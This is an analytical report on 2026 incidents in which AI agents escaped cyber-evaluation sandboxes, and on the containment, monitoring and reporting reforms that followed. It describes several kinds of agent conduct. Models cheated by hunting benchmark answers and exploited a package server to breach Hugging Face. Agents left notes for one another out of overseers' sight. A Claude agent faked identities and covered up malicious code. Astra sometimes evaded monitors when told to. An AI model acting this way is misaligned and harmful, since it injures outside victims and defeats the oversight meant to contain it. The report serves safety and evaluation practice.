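In August 2026 Frontier Security, a US startup, reported a case in which the agent appears to have compromised only the test score. The startup was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on defensive security tasks. Frontier expected its test environment to block outside access, but the network settings allowed some traffic out, including to the code-hosting site GitHub. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found the connection and used it to look for answers in the benchmark's public files. The model did not try to break into other companies' sites, according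 to *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Frontier ran the test using Inspect, software that AISI had supplied, though some coverage described this as an escape from AISI's sandbox. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. If both statements are true, Frontier had misconfigured the test without knowing it.

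Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also argued that the episode showed a lack of internal guardrails in Kimi K3, which made it "a very good hacking model". The episode is weak evidence for that, since every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it. Better evidence comes from a separate official test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the test also found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

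So a model did not need to be the strongest hacker to find this opening. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* quotes Frontier's lesson that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it". The Network's advice to disable internet access would not have helped much, because Frontier thought there was no internet access. The Network's advice to begin with small trial runs could have helped if Frontier had used one to do the same connection check that Irregular needed.

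## OpenAI's escaped test and its new internal rules

Like Kimi K3, OpenAI's models were looking for benchmark answers when they escaped an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026, but they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get them. OpenAI first described the incident as a single escape, on 21 July, but its technical report of 26 August shows that agents had been escaping through the same server since May.

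### The test and its one exit

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find a software flaw and build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran it on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The only permitted way out was through the internal package server, which ran a product called Artifactory.

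The package server failed as a control. It had an internet connection for fetching packages, and the agents found flaws that let them use it for other purposes. Some of the other isolation controls worked. On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules blocked a direct internet connection attempt by an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through the package server.

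The server also let the agents communicate, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Many runs shared the server, and agents began leaving notes on it with passwords and ways around restrictions, so a discovery in one run became available in all the others.

A sandbox is only as secure as the services an agent is allowed to use from inside it. Evaluators therefore have to check what each of those services can connect to, and assume that an agent may take the service over.

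Heavy agent activity crashed the server on 4 July, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the known flaw, removed a shared password and rebuilt the server, but left it connected to the research sandboxes. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. OpenAI disconnected the server from the sandboxes only after 20 July, when it understood what had happened.

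### Warnings before the break-in

Staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
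| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken over the package server | They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server | They began stopping the evaluation the same day |

When staff made the June decision, they knew that the scanning came from a hacking test, which may have made it look like expected behaviour. In a cyber evaluation, an alert about hacking is only useful if someone can quickly tell whether the target is in scope.

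In a post the same week as its first disclosure, OpenAI described a milder version of this behaviour that it had seen in another model. The model often kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to shut down the evaluation at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services. Some of the secrets belonged to the security tool that had raised the alert.

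By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Hugging Face had found it independently, using language models to separate real signals from noise in its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines.

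Hugging Face did not know at that point whose models had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July, when they found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. A company with weaker defences than Hugging Face might have had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

### The scale and the cause

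Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. In a July update, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

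METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour. Semafor reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks and that the evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used AI to analyse the evidence.

The benchmark's impossible tasks seem to have contributed a good deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that most agents had already found the correct flag by cheating. They kept hacking because they had read online that the benchmark also checks how an agent found its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the additional hacking did not improve their scores.

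Removing broken tasks and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop are therefore containment measures as well as good test design. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task or ask for clarification instead of trying riskier methods.

The test also lacked a safeguard that OpenAI offers customers of Codex, its coding agent, in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It would probably not have spoiled the measurement, because a reviewer that blocks only attacks on systems outside the scope would not necessarily lower the score.

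### Sandboxes, networks and weights

OpenAI announced its main new rules on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. The rule also covers software that a model's output could compromise, which would include a server like the one that failed. The strictest level applies to all cyber-related work, regardless of the model.

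According to the technical report, high-risk code must run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. Technical controls block all internet access for this work, including indirect access through another service, but tasks that need web pages may use a store of saved ones. OpenAI is also adding canaries and regularly using its own models to attack the barriers.

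The store of web pages is itself a permitted service, and agents had misused an earlier version in May to write to outside websites. OpenAI seems to have recognised this danger. In draft training practices published on 29 September, it recommends attacking every service a model could reach, such as the web store, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

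OpenAI also needed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without these controls. It shut down the research prototype in late July, moved its saved copies to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. It later extended encryption of saved copies to GPT-6 Astra, which was then its next major model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model of this class must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it internally.

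### The pauses

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model trains by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Work on Astra then had to meet the strictest requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of training and evaluation workloads were still on hold because they did not meet them. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first.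 eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller ones stayed paused.

These restrictions governed where staff could train and test Astra but did not stop its release. OpenAI released it on 3 September with separate safeguards for customers, 16 days after saying that much of the work on it was still paused.

The new barriers soon failed, on 20 September, when a network misconfiguration gave a research model in training limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In August, the company had said it designed its controls so that no single compromise would open a way to the internet. Either the full design was not yet in place for this model's training, or the controls were less independent than OpenAI thought.

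OpenAI restarted training on 1 October under a simpler rule that bars live internet access during frontier training. Agents instead use an offline collection of web material. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for most evaluations too, so some evaluations may still use it. The company's own attacking agents still found ways out of its virtual machines. OpenAI says it has fixed those flaws, but their discovery is a good reason not to rely on a virtual machine alone.

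### Monitoring every run

OpenAI already used AI systems to check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but these systems did not cover the July evaluations. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any internal use with tools.

Running a large model over every transcript would be expensive, so the system works in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a human response. First, small detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass possible problems to a reviewing model, which can send them to agents that investigate the full run. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.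 An outside evaluator who can only send a model prompts and read its answers could not copy the first layer, which requires access to the model's internals.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a problem. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could act for about an hour before anyone has to pause it. This response is much faster than in July, but an hour is still long enough for an agent to do harm. By November, OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the system that runs the models, so it can stop a model even if the research team hasn't built its own kill switch. Automatic shutdown for severe cases was still a goal in August.

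OpenAI replayed the July incident through the expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had spent three months studying the incident. The September escape is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but by then the model had already reached the internet.

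*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found gaps. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and told the testers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the testers had not verified the patches. The testers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

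Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This may be a sign of better behaviour, as OpenAI believes, but a model that reveals less would also receive fewer flags.

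An internal safety group reviews OpenAI's safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. In September the company adopted a voluntary framework for reporting misconduct by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six initial reports.

### Promises on outside testing

OpenAI also supplies models to outside evaluators, whose sandboxes it does not control. On 4 August, after agents had left the intended limits of tests by UK AISI and Irregular, OpenAI promised to review this arrangement in the coming weeks. The review was to cover:

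- how to identify higher-risk evaluations and agree on their scope
- how to assess requests for internet access or lowered safeguards
- what to expect of evaluators on isolation, credentials and monitoring
- when an evaluator must stop a test
- how evaluators report and escalate incidents

Evaluators need OpenAI's cooperation to test a model with its filters switched off, so OpenAI could require a tested sandbox and live monitoring in return. A reporting deadline would also help, since OpenAI heard about UK AISI's incident six days after the institute discovered it. But a company that sets the terms of its own independent tests could use strict conditions to keep out inconvenient evaluators.

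OpenAI promised to do this review but did not commit to publishing the result, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is finished. The containment rules it announced between August and November concern its own research systems. Its November account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has sections on research, internal use, public release and incident response, but no separate section on third-party testing.

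OpenAI also promised to convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies within weeks to strengthen shared practices, but it named no participants or date. The most specific joint project in the August post was Irregular's planned white paper on containment, which OpenAI said it would contribute to. In September, OpenAI invited comments on its draft practices for reinforcement learning, but these don't specify what sandbox an outside evaluator should build before asking for a model with its safeguards lowered.

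## The Irregular test environment and the promised white paper

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup founded in 2023, builds simulated networks and uses them to measure the hacking skills of unreleased models. It had 50 employees in September 2026, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used its tests, and all have disclosed that their models targeted real systems during them. Agents in Irregular's tests could connect to the internet, although the AI developers had told the agents they couldn't, whereas OpenAI's models had to exploit a software flaw to get out of the company's own test.

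### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular has publicly explained only one of the scenarios in any detail. Its August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that no real company or website uses such a name, but this time they missed a little-known domain that matched.

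The agents' instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. In the vast majority of runs, the agents stayed in that network. In a handful, they used the test environment's working internet connection to reach the real domain and broke in. The site lacked several common security measures, so it was easy for most leading models to exploit. One agent strayed to a different site with a similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials.

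The matching name would have done no harm on a closed network. Anthropic found that the open connection was also dangerous in other scenarios, where names were not the problem.

Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI reports that its model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still running.

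Meta's case became public on 5 August. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's recently released Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in an outside service that Meta did not name. Meta also learned of the breach from Irregular. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, and Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had reported. Google's case became public in mid-September. According to Globes, Google's models stopped the attack when they identified the website as real.

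### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

Anthropic was the first of the four to report the fault. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for signs that its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three cases, spread over six runs, all involving Irregular's environments:

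- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company whose name matched the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
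- In one run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The models had normal safety training but ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic applies to its public products. Anthropic later tested the filters of one public model, Claude Fable 5, on these cases and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

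The news took about a week to travel from Anthropic to Irregular and on to another client:

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review, finds signs of internet access and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
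| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its transcripts.

Anthropic stopped its own tests quickly, but Irregular did not hear from it for another four days. During that time, any other client's tests could have continued in an open environment.

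Harmful runs were also rare enough that ordinary spot checks could miss them. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A reviewer who read a random 1% of Anthropic's transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on just a sample.

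In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first scan had missed. They included a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, extending far beyond cyber evaluations. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

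So at least one of Irregular's tests had been open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular blames human error and a rushed schedule. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended for these tests. He called the fix very straightforward and said it took less than a day. Given the January case, he must mean less than a day after the discovery. He had still disclosed few technical details.

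The schedule helps explain the mistake. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on several models within 48 to 72 hours, and it changes the parameters between experiments, so a wrong setting could easily go unnoticed. The developers presumably share some responsibility, since they decide how long before a release to hand over a model.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects objections from security specialists. Irregular never said how many incidents there were, and it had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those that three clients had announced. Google's disclosure a few weeks later made that silence look worse. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outsiders could not test anything in the postmortem because it gave no dates, didn't name who was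 responsible for the corrective work and included no criteria for judging that work.

Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures were therefore not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three cases involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, correcting the one scenario with the unlucky name would have left the others exposed. The open internet connection is a more plausible common cause, and Irregular says elsewhere in the post that most of the issues resulted from internet access controls.

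The post-mortem also defends internet access in some tests. Like UK AISI, Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so an offline test can understate the danger. That argument doesn't excuse these incidents, because Irregular says it provided the access unintentionally. Nobody weighed the benefit of realism against the risk to outsiders or monitored the connection.

Anthropic's current rule partly accommodates Irregular's view. Cyber evaluations run without internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. The two companies may therefore disagree more about how much proof to require before allowing access than about whether to allow it.

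### Testing the connection before each run

Anthropic and Irregular both trusted that the environment was configured as intended. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been relying largely on this single layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox's only outbound connection leads to the model's own interface, with the access keys for that interface kept outside the sandbox.

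The check should run from inside the agent's environment, because a configuration file can look right while the network behaves differently. A short program can try to look up a public website, connect directly to an outside address, and fetch a page through any proxy it finds. If any attempt succeeds, the harness should not start. The check takes seconds, and the harness should repeat it at every launch. Irregular changed parameters between experiments, so a single check at the start of the contract would not have been enough.

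The same program can confirm that the intended target works. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.

A developer could also test the environment without relying on the evaluator's word, by asking for a dummy run in which a script tries to contact a server the developer owns. If the server records a visit, the environment allows outside connections.

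A connection test can't find an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models exploited. To find such flaws, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the tested model study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. It says people should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and that the model should be instructed to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic wants this testing to be lengthy when an evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. That seems hard to do properly within Irregular's usual two or three days, so developers who adopt the practice will probably have to hand over their models earlier.

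### Watching for connections during the run

Irregular says monitoring cyber evaluations is unusually difficult. The logs are full of attacks the agent is supposed to carry out, and existing tools flag most of them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling such tests.

It is hard for a monitor to decide whether a particular attack is within scope. Monitoring an offline test is much simpler because any traffic that reaches a public address is a fault, whatever the agent is trying to do, and a basic network rule can flag it.

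Such a rule also applies regardless of what the model claims. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning firmly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably detected the behaviour in the company's tests.

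### Names that nobody else can own

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. Rechecking is better than checking once, but its staff missed the matching domain in their first review and could miss another.

A safer choice is a name that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example for this kind of use, but a model that sees them may conclude that it is in an exercise and behave differently. The domain-name organisation ICANN reserved .internal for private networks in 2024. This ending looks more natural and would suit a scenario about a company's internal systems. If the scenario requires a public website, the evaluator can register its own domain.

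Names of software packages, email addresses and online accounts need the same care. The Mythos 5 case began with a fictional document with instructions for employees to install a package from the real public registry, where no package of that name existed. Reserved names reduce accidental attacks on one particular victim, but they do little to stop an agent that searches for a company and finds a similar one, as happened in one of Irregular's runs, so the network still has to be closed.

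### Prompts that remain correct when the network is wrong

Irregular was responsible for the test environment. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify where Claude could look for the flag. The agents therefore had a reason to think the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise.

The two companies could have avoided this by generating the prompt and the network rules from one shared file, so that any change would appear in both. Anthropic now also asks evaluators to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to treat the real internet as a simulated one.

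It is unclear how much better prompts would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It changed its view after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

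For part of the evidence, researchers restarted the recorded runs at chosen points with altered information. When they added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself in July may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

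Anthropic also built simulated tests modelled on the incidents, including a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in this task about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. These models always said that they thought the environment was simulated, which was true, so the figures may overstate what they would do to real systems. Still, an evaluator would be unwise to rely on a clear prompt alone.

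### Who has to tell whom

An open test environment at a shared evaluator concerns every client that used it, but each client normally sees only its own runs. Anthropic could warn Irregular, but only Irregular could work out which other clients to warn. Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI. The companies have not explained how they had agreed to handle such news, and Irregular now calls for clearer coordination between organisations.

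A contract could settle this in advance by requiring either party to tell the other the same day it suspects a containment failure, before confirming any harm. The evaluator would then suspend the environment and alert every client that had run tests in it. The contract should also specify who contacts outside victims. Models from several developers attacked the same domain, so its owner could have received several warnings, or none if each company had assumed another would send one.

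Irregular also wants the parties to agree beforehand on how they will share transcripts and other forensic evidence. Transcripts may contain stolen credentials and a developer's confidential information, and lawyers could easily delay an investigation by a week while they negotiate the terms.

Anthropic has published more about what it expects of evaluators than the other affected developers have. It paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices. The practices apply in full whenever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Testing has resumed on these terms, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

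Like OpenAI, Anthropic can enforce its terms by withholding its models. But the published list includes no deadline for reporting an incident and no instruction for evaluators to record each run's configuration. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, without explaining how it will check that they comply.

### The white paper is still missing

As of early December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published the white paper it promised in early August, so there are no requirements for anyone to follow yet. Irregular never gave a publication date and has not published a list of contributors, although OpenAI said it would take part.

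Irregular says the paper is meant to be open to everyone and to discuss when tests before a model's release should have internet access. It will also propose protocols and research for stronger models, for which Irregular expects that today's safeguards may not be enough. In September, Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes that clients wanted the company to lead joint research on how to proceed, and that it had not lost any clients over the incidents.

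The promised white paper would have to add a lot to Irregular's earlier guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from 2024, when the company was called Pattern Labs. The last part of that guide advises evaluators on question formats, time limits, misleading clues and the cost of upkeep. It lists simulated networks as one type of cyber evaluation but has no advice on isolating them.

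For now, the post-mortem is the best source on what Irregular is changing. It disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed the relevant logs. It also described several longer-term measures:

- With its clients, it will write down each test's setup, assumptions and parameters more clearly.
- Staff will manually review far more of what agents do during tests.
- A dedicated internal team will challenge the company's assumptions about security, containment and control of the models.
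- Staff will recheck scenarios and fictional names before each run.

The first measure addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic most directly. More manual review is less convincing, since Irregular itself says that manual review is necessary but insufficient for the volume of data. None of the four measures commits Irregular to testing the connection from inside the environment before each run. Irregular does promise new protocols to prevent setup mistakes, which may include such a test, but it has not described them.

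### A right to learn about old faults

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that clients use their contracts to prepare for faults discovered months after a run. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, listing the environment version, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether clients shared the system, and where to find the remaining evidence. It would have to notify a client of any serious defect in a configuration used in the client's runs, even if it found the defect during someone else's test. The client could then demand that the evaluator check which of the client's past runs used the faulty configuration and report the result.

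Large developers may get such answers informally because evaluators depend on their business. A smaller client has less influence and may not have its own transcripts. Ordinary contracts often require notice only when something happens to the client's own data or in its own test, so the evaluator could fix a shared fault without telling the client.

Anthropic's missed fourth case is good evidence for the proposal. The company had to use AI agents to work out which runs might have had internet access, and that search missed a whole set. A reliable record of each run's network access would have let the company find them with a simple database query.

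The record must contain what the network actually did. If Irregular had logged only the intended settings, its records would probably have listed the open runs as isolated, and a search for open runs would have missed them. The record should therefore include the result of the connection test at launch, which is another reason to run that test every time.

Storing these records would cost very little. At two kilobytes each, records for all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The engineering would cost more. SC Media notes that the team running a test is often separate from the team managing the harness, and that staff can change a configuration without recording which jobs used it. Irregular would have to connect these systems while running thousands of simulations in two or three days, but it would need much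 of the same information for its own fault investigations.

Full transcripts are harder to keep than configuration records. They can be long, since each run in Anthropic's four cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and an evaluator that stores such sensitive logs for years becomes a more attractive target for thieves. A sensible contract could have the evaluator keep the small configuration records for several years and the client keep the transcripts under tighter security for a shorter time.

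The right could also discourage evaluators from looking for old faults, since each discovery would lead to notices, questions and perhaps claims for damages. SC Media would limit the duty to material defects in systems that the client's runs used, which should keep notices manageable. It doesn't specify how long records should be kept. Anthropic's January case was at least six months old when the company found it, so a 90-day retention period would have been too short.

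## The UK AI Security Institute's incident and its rebuilt environment

AISI deliberately opened an internet connection, whereas Irregular left one open by mistake. In July 2026, agents used AISI's connection to act against real people and services, without having to break any barrier.

### Two ranges and an open connection

The test began on 25 July as a comparison of two cyber ranges, one already in use and one new. UK AISI put seven models through 122 runs, using virtual machines to keep the agents away from the institute's other systems. An agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag.

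AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it ran the models without their misuse filters. It meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. But as OpenAI explains, nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not forbid deceiving people outside the test. AISI says it was not previously clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

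AISI describes the open connection and the disabled filters as common practice in evaluations of advanced models. However, it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, so the agents instructed to attack had the least restricted connection. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled filters, he was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets.

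### Nineteen actions in ten runs

UK AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Claude Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
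| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs went out of scope, compared with 3% of Sol's. Most runs stayed in scope despite the open connection, so the behaviour was not quite as inevitable as Willison suggests. The five other models may have been less prone to going out of scope, or just less capable. With only 44 runs between them, their true rate of out-of-scope runs could also be as high as about 6%.

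Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. It invented identities to win the maintainers' approval, and when someone challenged the code in public, it tried to cover up what it had done.

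People outside AISI, who had not agreed to take part in the test, stopped this attempt. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer about the code, and the maintainer refused to approve it. A suspicious member of the public also ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

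Sol's two actions were less serious. It used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, though the server setup did not work. OpenAI says AISI still counted these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them.

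The leftover credential shows that the runs were not fully separate. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. AISI's agents could share information on a public website, which the institute could not wipe between runs, whereas OpenAI's agents had done so through an internal package server. The ten affected runs are therefore not independent evidence of how often a model does this.

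### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. Staff treated this as a security incident, halted the related tests and blocked use of the strongest models inside the institute. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They then reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

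The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught the behaviour and "stopped it quickly". That fairly describes the hour after the alert, but agents had been acting outside the scope since 25 July, and the technical report's timeline of the worst run alone covers 34.5 hours.

AISI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert when it did. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it had done the same things over an ordinary connection, its traffic would have looked much more like the tool downloads AISI had allowed, and the institute might have taken longer to notice.

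Ending the runs shut down Sol's exposed server because it was running inside the test environment, but the accounts, messages and code that agents had left on GitHub remained. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them and to notify the users the agents had contacted. A kill switch only works on what the evaluator controls, so a plan for shutting down a test with internet access also needs a list of outside companies to contact.

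AISI had not built a monitor for its own ranges, although it had plenty of expertise in monitoring. In December 2025 it had published a study of systems that look for sabotage by coding agents, and on 23 July, two days before the range test began, it published early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitors.

### Why the agents went out of scope

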